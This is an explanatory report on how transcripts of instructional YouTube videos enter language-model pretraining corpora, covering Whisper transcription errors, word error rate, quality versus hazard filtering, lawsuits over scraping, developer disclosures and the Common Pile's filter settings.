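# Transcribed speech from instructional video as training text for language models

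## How speech in a video becomes training text

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is about three quarters of an English word on average. Before developers tune the model to answer questions, they train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens. Most of that text comes from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, but some began as speech. A program called a speech recognizer can transcribe the soundtrack of an online video, and the transcript then goes into the corpus like any other document. OpenAI reportedly did this with YouTube videos, and some developers of public corpora describe the practice in detail.

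In many online videos, someone demonstrates a task, such as baking a loaf or cutting a joint, and explains it along the way. Transcripts of this narration are procedural content, meaning text that explains how to do a task step by step. Nearly all of it is harmless, but a little of the instruction on the internet could help someone cause serious harm, and some developers try to remove such text before training. It is much less clear whether they filter transcripts as they filter web pages, whether misheard words and informal speech make the filters miss more, and how much instruction enters training through transcripts. The answers depend partly on how speech is converted to text.

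### From video to document

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) documents the full process of turning video into corpus text. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including YouTube.

The first step is to choose the videos. Kandpal and colleagues picked more than 2,000 channels by hand, partly to avoid channels that re-upload other people's work under a false license, and collected over 1.1 million videos totaling more than 470,000 hours. Automated searches can cover more channels. For *YODAS v3*, a corpus meant for training speech recognizers, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube for keywords drawn from Wikipedia in each language and kept only videos under a Creative Commons license. Developers can also select by topic. For *VideoBERT*, an early Google system that learned from pictures and narration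 together, Sun, Myers and colleagues (2019) used YouTube's topic labels to find videos about cooking and recipes, then dropped those longer than 15 minutes, which left 312,000. The selection method largely determines how much instruction the corpus will hold, because a search on encyclopedia keywords returns a mixture of videos, while a search on "recipe" returns mostly instructional ones.

The developer then extracts the audio. Many recognizers accept only short stretches of sound, so software cuts the audio into segments (30 seconds each for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer). The recognizer transcribes each segment, and the software joins the transcripts in order into one document. Words can be missing where the segments join. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports that the recognizer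 sometimes fails to transcribe the first or last few words of a segment.

Filtering comes next. Kandpal and colleagues assembled a set of tools for the non-code parts of the Common Pile and chose which ones to use for each source. The tools include a classifier that discards non-English text, a test for garbled text, classifiers for toxic language, and pattern-matching rules that strip boilerplate and mask email addresses and phone numbers.

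The next step is to remove duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues count two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of twenty consecutive words). This works well on copied web pages but probably less well on transcripts. Suppose two speech recognizers transcribe the same video, and their transcripts differ in one word in a hundred, at random. The chance that a run of twenty words matches is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which is below the threshold. Real differences cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but both transcripts could easily remain in the dataset.

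The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how often each source will appear in training. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate test model on each of the larger sources, for 28 billion tokens, and gave more weight to the sources whose models performed well. They aimed to repeat no source more than six times over a training run of a trillion tokens. A source's share of the text used in training can therefore differ a good deal from its share of the stored corpus.

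### Who or what wrote the transcript

A developer can either download a video's existing captions or run a speech recognizer on its audio. The video's creator may have written and uploaded the existing captions, or the platform may have generated them automatically.

Captions written by a video's creator should be the most accurate, since the creator knows what was said and how to spell it, but they are scarce. The first version of *YODAS* (2024) held 86,000 hours of video with manual captions, 336,000 hours with automatic captions, and 144,000 hours with none. In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues found manual captions on only 3.7% of the data, down from 20% in the version before. They suggest that creators now write fewer captions because automatic ones have become good enough. That is a plausible guess, but some of the fall could also be due to the two versions' different search methods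 and mixes of languages.

An uploaded transcript may not have been written by a person, either. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the public internet and found that many of the transcripts were the output of speech recognizers. Signs of this included text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, and repeated lines. Removing every transcript with a repeated line cut the data by 39.9%. They also compared uploaded transcripts with machine-generated ones for the same audio and discarded those that differed too much, which on its own removed 54.8% of the data. Some of the discarded files were incomplete, out of sync with the audio, or unrelated to it.

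A platform's automatic captions come from whichever speech recognizer it was running when it made them, so a corpus built from them can mix errors from several generations of recognizer. Captions are also short. In *YODAS*, they lasted an average of 3.2 seconds in the automatic set and 5.6 seconds in the manual set, because YouTube tends to split speech into small pieces. A pipeline that keeps the line breaks between captions produces a document with very short lines and sentences split across them.

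A developer that transcribes videos with its own speech recognizer gets errors that are at least consistent, because the same program produced every transcript. The developer can measure those errors on a sample and, if they are bad enough, transcribe the audio again. Doing the same for a caption file of unknown origin requires obtaining the audio first.

### How Whisper works

Older speech recognizers had three separate parts, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026): one mapped audio to speech sounds, another mapped those sounds to written characters, and a language model assembled the characters into likely words and phrases. Current systems, such as Whisper, use a single neural network for the whole process. Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's design in full.

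Whisper first turns the audio into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The original version used 80 bands and took a reading every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of speech became a grid of 80 by 3,000. A network called the encoder then halves the grid's length and converts it into a series of vectors, each carrying information about one moment and the sounds around it.

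A second network, the decoder, writes the text. It begins with markers for the language, the task (transcription or translation into English) and whether to include time marks. Then it predicts one token at a time, using both the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written. The decoder is thus a small language model that takes sound as an extra input. For example, "knead" and "need" sound identical, but if the next words are "the dough", a model trained on enough text about baking will tend to produce the right spelling.

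The same mechanism produces two failures that Radford and colleagues found in Whisper: it could get stuck repeating a phrase, or output text entirely unrelated to the audio. In the model card for *whisper large v3*, OpenAI attributes such failures to the model combining next-word prediction with transcription. The invented text may read well, so a filter that looks for garbled writing may miss it.

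Whisper transcribes recordings longer than 30 seconds by moving a 30-second window through the audio. When speech runs past the end of a window, the next window starts at the beginning of the unfinished segment. If the text from a window compresses too easily, which is a sign of repetition, or if the model gave the words a low probability, the software transcribes the window again with more randomness in the choice of tokens. Radford and colleagues call these measures a workaround, and an error in one window can still make the transcript of the next one worse.

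The first Whisper models trained on 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI found on the internet with transcripts attached. Of these, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English text. OpenAI tried to remove machine-made transcripts because it feared the model would learn to write "transcript-ese". Whisper large-v3, however, later trained on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts of the original sort and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier model, Whisper large-v2. It made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across many languages, so the practice evidently did no overall harm, though the newer model could learn the older one's habits.

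### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is word error rate, which *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) gives as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recognizer substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in a correct reference transcript. The scoring program aligns the two texts to minimize the total number of errors.

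Suppose a baker says "knead the dough for ten minutes then let it rest until doubled", and a speech recognizer outputs "need the dough for ten minutes then let rest until it doubled". It has substituted "need" for "knead", deleted "it" after "let", and inserted "it" before "doubled". That makes three errors in twelve spoken words, an error rate of 25%. A second recognizer whose only mistake is "two minutes" for "ten minutes" has an error rate of one in twelve, about 8%. That is a third of the first recognizer's rate, but anyone who follows the second transcript will knead the dough for too little time.

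Word error rate counts all words equally, so it doesn't show whether the errors fall on words that matter to a cook or affect a filter. It can also exceed 100%, because a recognizer that gets stuck repeating text may insert more words than the speaker said.

Most published scores ignore punctuation as well. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes punctuation, capitalization and fillers such as "um" before scoring, since recognizers differ in whether they write them. This makes the comparison of word recognition fair, but it leaves out much of what makes text readable. In tests of dictation in quiet conditions, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that the best system's error rate on English rose from 3.9% to 8.8% when capitalization and punctuation were counted.

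### Accuracy, speed and price in 2026

The best speech recognizers of 2005 got 20% to 30% of words wrong, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, while the top system on the Open ASR Leaderboard now gets around 4.4% wrong. Its error rate is about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Most instructional narration is closer to spontaneous speech.

Whisper is no longer among the most accurate transcription systems. In Srivastav and colleagues' figures for March 2026, which cover 86 systems, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 7.44% on short English clips, compared with 5.42% for the best system, Cohere Labs Transcribe. On long recordings, which are the better guide to video, Whisper's error rate was 11.2%, compared with 7.32% for the best system, ElevenLabs Scribe v2.

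Newer commercial systems do better still. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* tracks accuracy, speed and price, and a few of its entries show how much these vary. Speed is in seconds of audio per second of processing, and prices are converted to dollars per hour of audio.

| System | Word error rate | Speed | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (Alibaba) | 1.7% | 20× | $0.17 |
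| Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1.9% | 56× | $0.20 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | 2.0% | 342× | $0.10 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 (on Together AI) | 4.5% | 628× | $0.09 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo (on Groq) | 4.6% | 400× | $0.04 |

These error rates are not comparable with those of the Open ASR Leaderboard, because the test recordings differ. Half of the score comes from Artificial Analysis's own AgentTalk recordings and the rest from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls, so error rates may be higher for speech over background noise, such as a stand mixer. Error rates also vary by hosting service, with Whisper Large v3 scoring 4.1% on one and 10.1% on another. On December 3, 2026, Microsoft announced a successor, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, which transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds, also for $0.10.

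At these prices, transcribing all 470,000 hours of the Common Pile's video would cost about $19,000 with the cheapest system in the table and $47,000 with MAI-Transcribe-2. Either sum is trivial next to the cost of training a large model, so a developer who holds the audio has little financial reason to accept poor captions. But Kandpal and colleagues collected their material in late 2024 and transcribed the videos with Whisper, and the errors from that pass will stay in the text until someone transcribes the audio again.

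### What the text leaves out

Even a transcript with no errors is an incomplete record of a lesson. Suppose a baker says "add about this much water, then keep going like this until it looks like that". A reader of the transcript learns that water goes in and the order of the steps, but not how much water to add, how to move the hands, or what finished dough looks like, because the baker conveyed those by pointing and showing. The transcript also omits anything the baker does in silence.

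A quantity missing from the speech sometimes appears on the screen or in a list of ingredients under the video. A pipeline that keeps only the speech loses this information, but Chen and colleagues save each video's written description with its transcript.

A speaker may also refer to something that is not in view, even in an instructional video, warn Sun and colleagues, who wanted their system to learn which words went with which images. In 2019, YouTube's speech recognizer gave them an unpunctuated stream of words, so they had to run another model to add punctuation and divide the text into sentences. In one sample, from a cake-decorating video, the speaker tells viewers to work on a clean surface, but the transcript almost certainly mishears the word and reads "on a clean service". A program that looks for particular words would not correct this error, though a human reader easily would.

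### Quality filters and hazard filters

Developers filter text for different reasons. A quality filter removes text that is badly written, garbled or uninformative. A hazard filter removes text whose subject could help someone cause serious harm, such as knowledge useful for weapons. The two can give opposite results for the same text. A quality filter will keep a clear, well-organized account of a dangerous process, but it may remove a harmless transcript about sourdough that rambles and has no full stops.

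Heavy filtering can therefore leave a corpus with no protection against hazardous content. For example, the toxicity classifiers that Kandpal and colleagues used were trained on a collection of abusive online comments, so they respond to insults and obscenity, which a calm explanation of something dangerous doesn't contain. A quality filter may remove some hazardous transcripts because they are garbled, but developers should not count on that, particularly as speech recognizers improve.

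Two numbers describe how well a hazard filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer wants to remove everything about baking bread from 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which are about bread.

| | About bread | Not about bread |
|---|---|---|
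| Filter flags it | 80 | 198 |
| Filter lets it through | 20 | 9,702 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even at this low rate, most of the 278 flagged transcripts have nothing to do with bread, because transcripts on other subjects far outnumber those about bread. The developer can make the filter stricter to catch some of the 20 bread transcripts it missed, but this would also remove more harmless text.

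Transcription errors could shift these numbers. The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence flags a document. If "knead" is on the list and the recognizer transcribes it as "need", that match fails. A single error rarely matters in a long video about bread, because the baker will also say "dough", "yeast" and "oven", but a short video gives the filter fewer chances to match. Suppose errors let ten more bread transcripts through. Recall drops from 80% to 70%, and the false positive rate does not change. The total removed falls only from 278 to 268, so a developer who tracked just that total would probably not notice.

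## What reporting, court records and company documents show

Kandpal and colleagues published each step that turned their videos into training text. The companies behind the most widely used models publish far less, and most of what the public knows about their use of transcripts comes from journalists and lawsuits. These sources provide fairly good evidence that several companies trained on transcripts, but very little evidence about whether the companies filtered the transcripts.

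### The New York Times report

In April 2024 The New York Times reported, in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.*, that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper and trained GPT-4 on the text. That is more than twice as much video as in the Common Pile. According to the Times, OpenAI ran short of English text in 2021. Employees discussed whether taking the videos would break YouTube's rules, and a team including its president, Greg Brockman, went ahead. The Times also reported that Google had transcribed YouTube videos to train its own models.

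The Times relied on people it did not name. Confino (2024) then asked OpenAI and Google about the claims for the Fortune article *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a ‘Shakespearean tragedy’*. An OpenAI spokesperson did not answer specific questions about YouTube and said only that the company used many sources, including public data and partnerships. A Google spokesperson had "seen unconfirmed reports" about OpenAI and said that YouTube's terms forbid unauthorized scraping.

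Google said more about its own models. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had already said that Google trains on some YouTube content under contracts with individual creators, and the spokesperson repeated this to Confino. The statement doesn't specify whether Google uses transcripts, sound or pictures, or which models it trains on them.

The account of OpenAI is probably accurate, because it is specific, it names a senior executive, and OpenAI passed up an easy chance to deny it. But it is a single account, and retellings make its figure look better supported than it is. Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio* takes its information from the Times, and its headline gives the figure as "millions" while its text gives "one million". The main lawsuit over transcripts also cites the Times.

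The figure also measures what OpenAI transcribed, which may be more than it used to train GPT-4. A developer could transcribe a million hours, discard a third of the text as garbled or repetitive, and train on the rest. The Times did not report what, if anything, OpenAI removed before training, because it was investigating where the companies got their text and whether they were allowed to take it.

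### The YouTube Subtitles dataset

A smaller collection, YouTube Subtitles, is better documented. It holds the subtitles of 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels and is part of the Pile, a large public corpus that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020. Proof News examined it in July 2024 in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Journalists could examine the text, match it to videos on YouTube, and then look for companies that had described training on the Pile in papers and posts.

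Proof News found that Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg, Databricks and Anthropic had trained models on the Pile, a corpus that includes YouTube subtitles. Anthropic and Salesforce confirmed that they had used it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the Pile contains only "a very small subset of YouTube subtitles", and referred questions about YouTube's terms to the Pile's creators. Salesforce said it had used the corpus for academic and research purposes, though it later released the resulting model to the public. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Bloomberg and Databricks did not reply. Proof News warns that its list is incomplete, because companies often keep their training data secret.

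The dataset contains 489 million words, which at 150 words a minute would be about 54,000 hours of speech, or a twentieth of what OpenAI reportedly transcribed. The actual number of hours is lower because many of the subtitles are translations of others in the set. Some of the content is educational. The creator found videos using search terms that included "cake recipe" and "quantum chromodynamics", and the set includes Khan Academy, 871 videos from Crash Course and 140 from a channel of chemistry and other science tutorials. It also includes entertainment, such as late-night comedy and 146 videos of a talking parrot.

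Proof News reporters found thousands of examples of profanity in the subtitles, along with racial and gender slurs. This is one of the few public observations of what filtering left behind. Salesforce's developers had also flagged profanity in the Pile and warned of "vulnerabilities and safety concerns". Any cleaning before the dataset's release therefore missed some language that a simple blocklist could catch. The finding is weak evidence about hazard filters, and it describes only the public copy. Each company could have run its own filters on the Pile before training, which Proof News could not check.

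More than 12,000 of the videos had disappeared from YouTube by the time of the investigation. At least one creator had deleted their entire online presence, yet the text of their videos stayed in the dataset. The text of a video that YouTube took down as dangerous would stay too. YouTube's moderation therefore keeps a video out of a corpus only if YouTube removes it before a developer collects the text.

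### The lawsuit over transcripts

YouTube creators have brought many lawsuits against AI companies, but most are about systems that generate video. The main one about transcripts is *Millette v. OpenAI*. David Millette, a YouTube user in Massachusetts, filed it in August 2024 on behalf of everyone in the United States whose videos OpenAI had transcribed for training.

The complaint in *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) offers little evidence of its own, and its account of the transcription comes from the Times. Millette's lawyers point out that two of the largest public speech collections hold only 450,000 hours between them, too few to account for Whisper's training audio. They correctly conclude that OpenAI must have found speech elsewhere, but this does not establish that it used Whisper to produce text for GPT-4. The lawyers also infer that OpenAI's language models were trained on YouTube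 transcripts, because such transcripts are one of the largest available bodies of natural language. That gives OpenAI a motive to use the transcripts but does not prove that it did.

In the complaint, Millette describes transcription and then training, without mentioning filtering. He did not need to mention it, because his claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition would be equally strong if OpenAI had removed some videos before training.

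OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2024, calling it a "carbon copy" of claims that courts had already rejected, according to Law360's *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The creators later stopped opposing dismissal of their state-law claims, and a judge dismissed those claims in March 2025, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The case continued as a copyright suit. The creators withdrew similar suits against Nvidia and Google, according to *YouTube creator Petryazhna (of Millette suit) voluntarily dismisses suit v. Google* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright litigation.

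In April 2025 the federal Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation moved the OpenAI case to New York, to join suits by authors and newspapers. Its *Transfer Order* (2025) describes the creators' claim as concerning "transcripts of those videos" and the training of language models. This is the panel's summary of the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has yet found to be true. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) still listed the case as active on August 31, 2026.

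By the time of the order, the defendants had given the plaintiffs petabytes of data from their training sets. An expert could search that data for transcripts of known videos and, if the defendants also produced the unfiltered text, compare the two versions to see what the filters had removed. The lawyers had taken only four depositions by then and expected to need at least forty more in the class actions alone, so the people who built the data pipeline may yet describe it under oath. Evidence exchanged in discovery usually stays confidential unless one side puts it in a public filing, and a copyright plaintiff has little reason to file the details of a hazard filter.

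### The lawsuits over video generators

A newer group of suits has attracted more attention in 2026. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, sued Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, making essentially the same claim each time, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026). It also sued Snap. The products in dispute make or model video, though headlines saying that the companies scraped YouTube "to train AI" make the cases sound like the Times story.

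The complaint in *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* shows how such a case works. The plaintiffs say that Apple trained a text-to-video model on Panda-70M, a dataset drawn from millions of YouTube videos, and they count their own videos in it. One plaintiff, Matt Fisher, teaches golf, and many of his videos are instructional. Eight of them are in the dataset. A video model might learn from these what a golf swing looks like, but the suit is not about Fisher's spoken advice ending up as text in a language model. (One Law360 summary, *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*, refers to "large language model products", which doesn't match the complaint.)

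The other suits concern similar products:

- The suit against OpenAI targets its Sora video generator, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v OpenAI Inc*.
- The *Class Action Complaint* against Nvidia targets Cosmos, which Nvidia markets as a "world model" and which learns from video.
- Amazon's case is about Nova Reel, another video generator. Amazon argued that the plaintiffs had failed to link it to particular datasets and called their allegations "entirely speculative", as Law360 reported in *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.
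- ByteDance's case covers models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

The plaintiffs rely on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. They say that YouTube streams its videos in short pieces through temporary links, scrambles the addresses of the underlying files and blocks computers that request too many. They allege that the companies got around these defenses. Apple replied that the defenses are not access controls, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026). In Apple's view, YouTube's protections only hinder copying, which section 1201(a) does not cover.

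So far, judges have mostly let the cases continue. In August, Snap lost its attempt to end its case, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). In October, the judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, as Law360 reported in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Apple lost a week later, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). A New York judge also refused to dismiss a similar suit against Runway, a company known for its video generators, as Law360 reported in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The plaintiffs suing Meta agreed to drop their US claims, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs drop US claims accusing Meta of scraping YouTube videos*. The rulings don't establish what the companies did, because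 a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

These cases are unlikely to reveal much about how companies filter transcripts. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, the violation happened when the company got past YouTube's defenses, so what it did with the material afterwards would matter little. The suits do suggest that several large developers hold, or held, a lot of YouTube video. They could transcribe the audio at little expense, but that isn't evidence that any of them did.

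The outcome could still affect how developers obtain transcripts. To run Whisper on a video, a developer must first get the audio, which probably means getting past the same defenses. According to Proof News, the script behind YouTube Subtitles requested captions just as a viewer's browser does, so downloading existing captions may not require getting past them. If the creators win, developers who don't want to license video might use existing captions, whose errors would be harder for them to measure or fix.

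### What developers say about their filters

Developers usually publish a document called a system card or model card with each major model. Most of it describes tests of the finished model, but a few sentences typically cover the training data. Those sentences are the closest thing to an official statement about filtering that data.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model in the Times story. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-4 on public data, such as text from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies. It declined to describe the dataset further, citing competition and safety. It described one filter, which combined classifiers with a list of words to reduce the amount of erotic text. OpenAI may also have used a hazard filter, but the report doesn't describe one.

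Later documents differ in how much they disclose, but these all describe some filtering: OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), *gpt-oss model card* (2025) and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025); Google's model card for *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025); Anthropic's system card for *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4* (2025); and Meta's announcement of *Llama 4* (2025).

| Model | Audio or video named as training data | What the developer says it filtered for |
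|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | Erotic text |
| GPT-4o | Audio and video | Harmful content and information hazards, including weapons of mass destruction |
| gpt-oss | No (text only) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge |
| GPT-5 | No | Harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Audio and video | "Safety" and quality, with no subjects listed |
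| Claude Opus 4 | No | Not specified |
| Llama 4 | Video | Not specified |

Only GPT-4o and gpt-oss have a clearly described hazard filter, and the two are largely the same because OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. None of the seven descriptions mentions transcripts.

OpenAI ran the gpt-oss filter over a text-only dataset, so the filter could in principle work on transcripts as easily as on web pages. If the dataset included transcripts and OpenAI filtered all of it, then the filter examined them. Both conditions are plausible, but the card confirms neither. It also doesn't give the filter's recall on any kind of text, so a developer might filter every transcript and still miss many of the hazardous ones.

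GPT-4o and Gemini are trained directly on audio, which a text filter can't process. Developers could transcribe each recording and run the filter on the transcript, but transcription errors could then let hazardous speech through, even though the model isn't trained on the transcript. Neither OpenAI nor Google explains how it handles this.

Anthropic has also published an experiment on removing weapons-related text before training. This shows that the company has worked on the problem, but not that it applied the same filter to the training data for its released models, or to transcripts.

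The companies have since replaced all these models, and a developer can change its data and filters with every release. In the unusually long *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Reflection Team describes Beam, a newer model with openly released weights that was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report's main headings on pretraining data cover web pages, code, and scientific and PDF documents, but not audio or video. This makes a large, separate collection of transcripts less likely but doesn't rule one out, and a web crawl would still pick up transcripts that many websites publish as ordinary pages. Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. A model can refuse to share something it learned in training, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how well the developer filtered the data.

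### What the law requires developers to disclose

Two recent laws require developers to publish more about their training data. Both could help show who trains on transcripts, but neither requires developers to disclose enough to determine how well they filter the transcripts.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and summaries for older models are due by August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must state which kinds of media they used, including text, audio and video, and roughly how much of each. They must also list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. A developer that scraped large amounts of YouTube would therefore probably have to name it.

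That would still leave much unclear. A transcript begins as audio but is text by the time a language model is trained on it, so a developer might reasonably count it as either. And if YouTube appeared on a list of domains, readers could not tell whether the developer had used transcripts, video descriptions or comments.

In the template, developers give a general account of how they removed illegal content. Much of the technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is legal to publish, so a developer could answer this question fully without mentioning a filter for hazardous content.

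California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and the types of data it contains. They must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. This requirement comes closer to covering filtering than anything in the European template. But the law requires only a summary, and a sentence about filtering "for quality and safety" would add nothing to what model cards already contain. Readers would need the share of documents that each filter removed, broken down by source, to learn whether developers treated transcripts the same way as web pages.

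### Why silence is hard to interpret

When a company confirms that it trained on a dataset, as Anthropic and Salesforce did for the Pile, this can establish that transcripts entered training. Reporting based on insiders' accounts can make this likely, as with OpenAI. There is no comparable evidence about whether or how companies filtered the transcripts. Journalists and plaintiffs had little reason to ask about filtering, and developers describe their filters in a sentence or two, rarely distinguishing between sources.

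The companies may have filtered transcripts without saying so. The simplest pipeline puts all text through the same filters, and a company that uses one has no particular reason to mention transcripts. However, a general statement about "safety filtering" does not necessarily cover them, since a developer may clean each source separately, as Kandpal and colleagues did. OpenAI also has a legal reason not to describe any filtering of YouTube transcripts, because doing so would mean admitting that it had them.

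## What the documentation of open corpora shows about filtering

Developers who release their training text often publish its cleaning steps too, so outsiders can compare how they treated transcripts and web pages. The Common Pile, released in June 2025, has the most detailed record. Kandpal and colleagues cleaned each source separately and list the settings for each. They filtered the transcripts much as they filtered the web pages and used no hazard filter on either.

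### The Common Pile's filters

The settings below are for the YouTube transcripts, pages from the public web archive Common Crawl, scanned books published before 1929, and recipes from the website Foodista. Kandpal and colleagues don't give a unit for length.

| Filter | YouTube transcripts | Web pages | Scanned books | Foodista recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for being in English | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | None | Above 0.5 |
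| Quality classifier | None | Above 0.0001 | None | None |
| Minimum length | 100 | 100 | None | 100 |
| Likelihood test for garbled text | None | None | Above −20 | None |
| Toxicity classifiers | Cutoff of 0.1 | Cutoff of 0.1 | Cutoff of 0.1 | None |
| Masking of personal data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clean-up rules for that source | No | No | Yes | No |

In these settings, the only difference between the filtering of transcripts and web pages is the quality classifier, and Kandpal and colleagues set its threshold "extremely low" so that it removed only very noisy pages. The web pages also went through cleaning that the settings don't list. The data card for Common Pile's *Creative Commons Common Crawl*, the dataset of these pages, describes stripping boilerplate, removing duplicates, and applying rules from Google's C4 corpus and DeepMind's Gopher model. Some of these rules remove pages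 with JavaScript, curly braces or the dummy text "Lorem ipsum". A transcript about bread is unlikely to contain any of those, so skipping these particular rules made little difference.

The Foodista recipes got less filtering than the YouTube transcripts. If someone read a Foodista recipe aloud in a YouTube video, the transcript would go through toxicity classifiers that were not applied to the written recipe.

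The scanned books had a test for garbled text that the transcripts did not. It uses a unigram model, which is essentially a list of words with the frequency of each in a large collection of text. Kandpal and colleagues don't print the formula, but a fixed cutoff makes sense only for an average over the words of a document:

score = [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)] / n

Here p(w) is the frequency of a word and n is the number of words. Scanning errors produce strings such as "tbe dougb", which almost never occur in ordinary text, so they lower the score. Speech recognizers mostly output real words. If "need" makes up one word in 2,000 and "knead" one in a million, then with natural logarithms "need" contributes −7.6 to the sum and "knead" −13.8, so a recognizer that mishears "knead" as "need" raises the document's score. A transcript in which the recognizer kept repeating a common phrase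 would also pass. Kandpal and colleagues therefore lost little by not running this test on transcripts. To find a recognizer's errors in text alone, a developer would need a test that accounts for word order.

None of the seven filters screens for hazardous subjects, and Kandpal and colleagues did not apply such a filter to any source. They may not have considered one urgent. In their announcement of the corpus, they wrote that the threat from non-consensual intimate images was "far more substantiated" than the threat from malware or information about weapons.

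The developers gave transcripts less weight than web pages, using the web pages six times in the main training run and the transcripts once. For the final phase of training, they kept only sources they considered high quality and left the transcripts out. Their test runs don't explain the low weight, because they tested only sources large enough to fill 28 billion tokens with fewer than four repeats. They assumed that smaller sources were good and planned to use them six times. At 4.7 billion tokens, the transcripts would have needed about six repeats, so this rule should have covered them, but the developers evidently thought them less useful. A low weight reduces how often a model is trained on a hazardous passage but doesn't remove the passage from the data.

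### Why the web pages shrank so much more

Kandpal and colleagues also report how many documents each source had before and after filtering. At first sight, filtering appears to have removed a relatively small share of the transcripts.

| Source | Documents before | Documents after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube transcripts | 1,129,692 | 998,104 | 12% |
| Web pages | 51,054,412 | 6,852,137 | 87% |
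| Independent wikis (Wikiteam) | 219,139,368 | 26,931,807 | 88% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 63,969,938 | 16,311,574 | 75% |
| Foodista recipes | 72,090 | 65,640 | 9% |
| UK parliamentary debates | 51,552 | 47,909 | 7% |

The quality classifier probably doesn't explain the gap, since the independent wikis lost an even larger share of their documents without one. Their filters were the same as the transcripts' except for a higher minimum length, 700 instead of 100, which probably removed a great many stubs. Because of copyright, the developers also dropped wikis that seemed to consist of copied material, such as song lyrics or transcripts. This would have excluded some transcripts posted as ordinary web pages.

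Duplicates probably account for much of the drop in web pages. Common Pile describes the filtered data as both filtered and deduplicated. The web pages came from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl taken over more than a decade, so the same page could appear many times. Kandpal and colleagues count 259.7 million documents across the snapshots, about five times the "before" figure, which suggests that many copies had already been removed before that figure was counted. Transcripts from channels that post original videos would contain far fewer duplicates. The developers may also have removed some web pages because they doubted their licenses. Kandpal and colleagues don't report how many documents each step removed, so the totals can't show whether they held transcripts to a lower standard.

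Foodista and the parliamentary debates are fairer comparisons because each comes from a single organized source with few repeats. They lost 9% and 7%, close to the transcripts' 12%.

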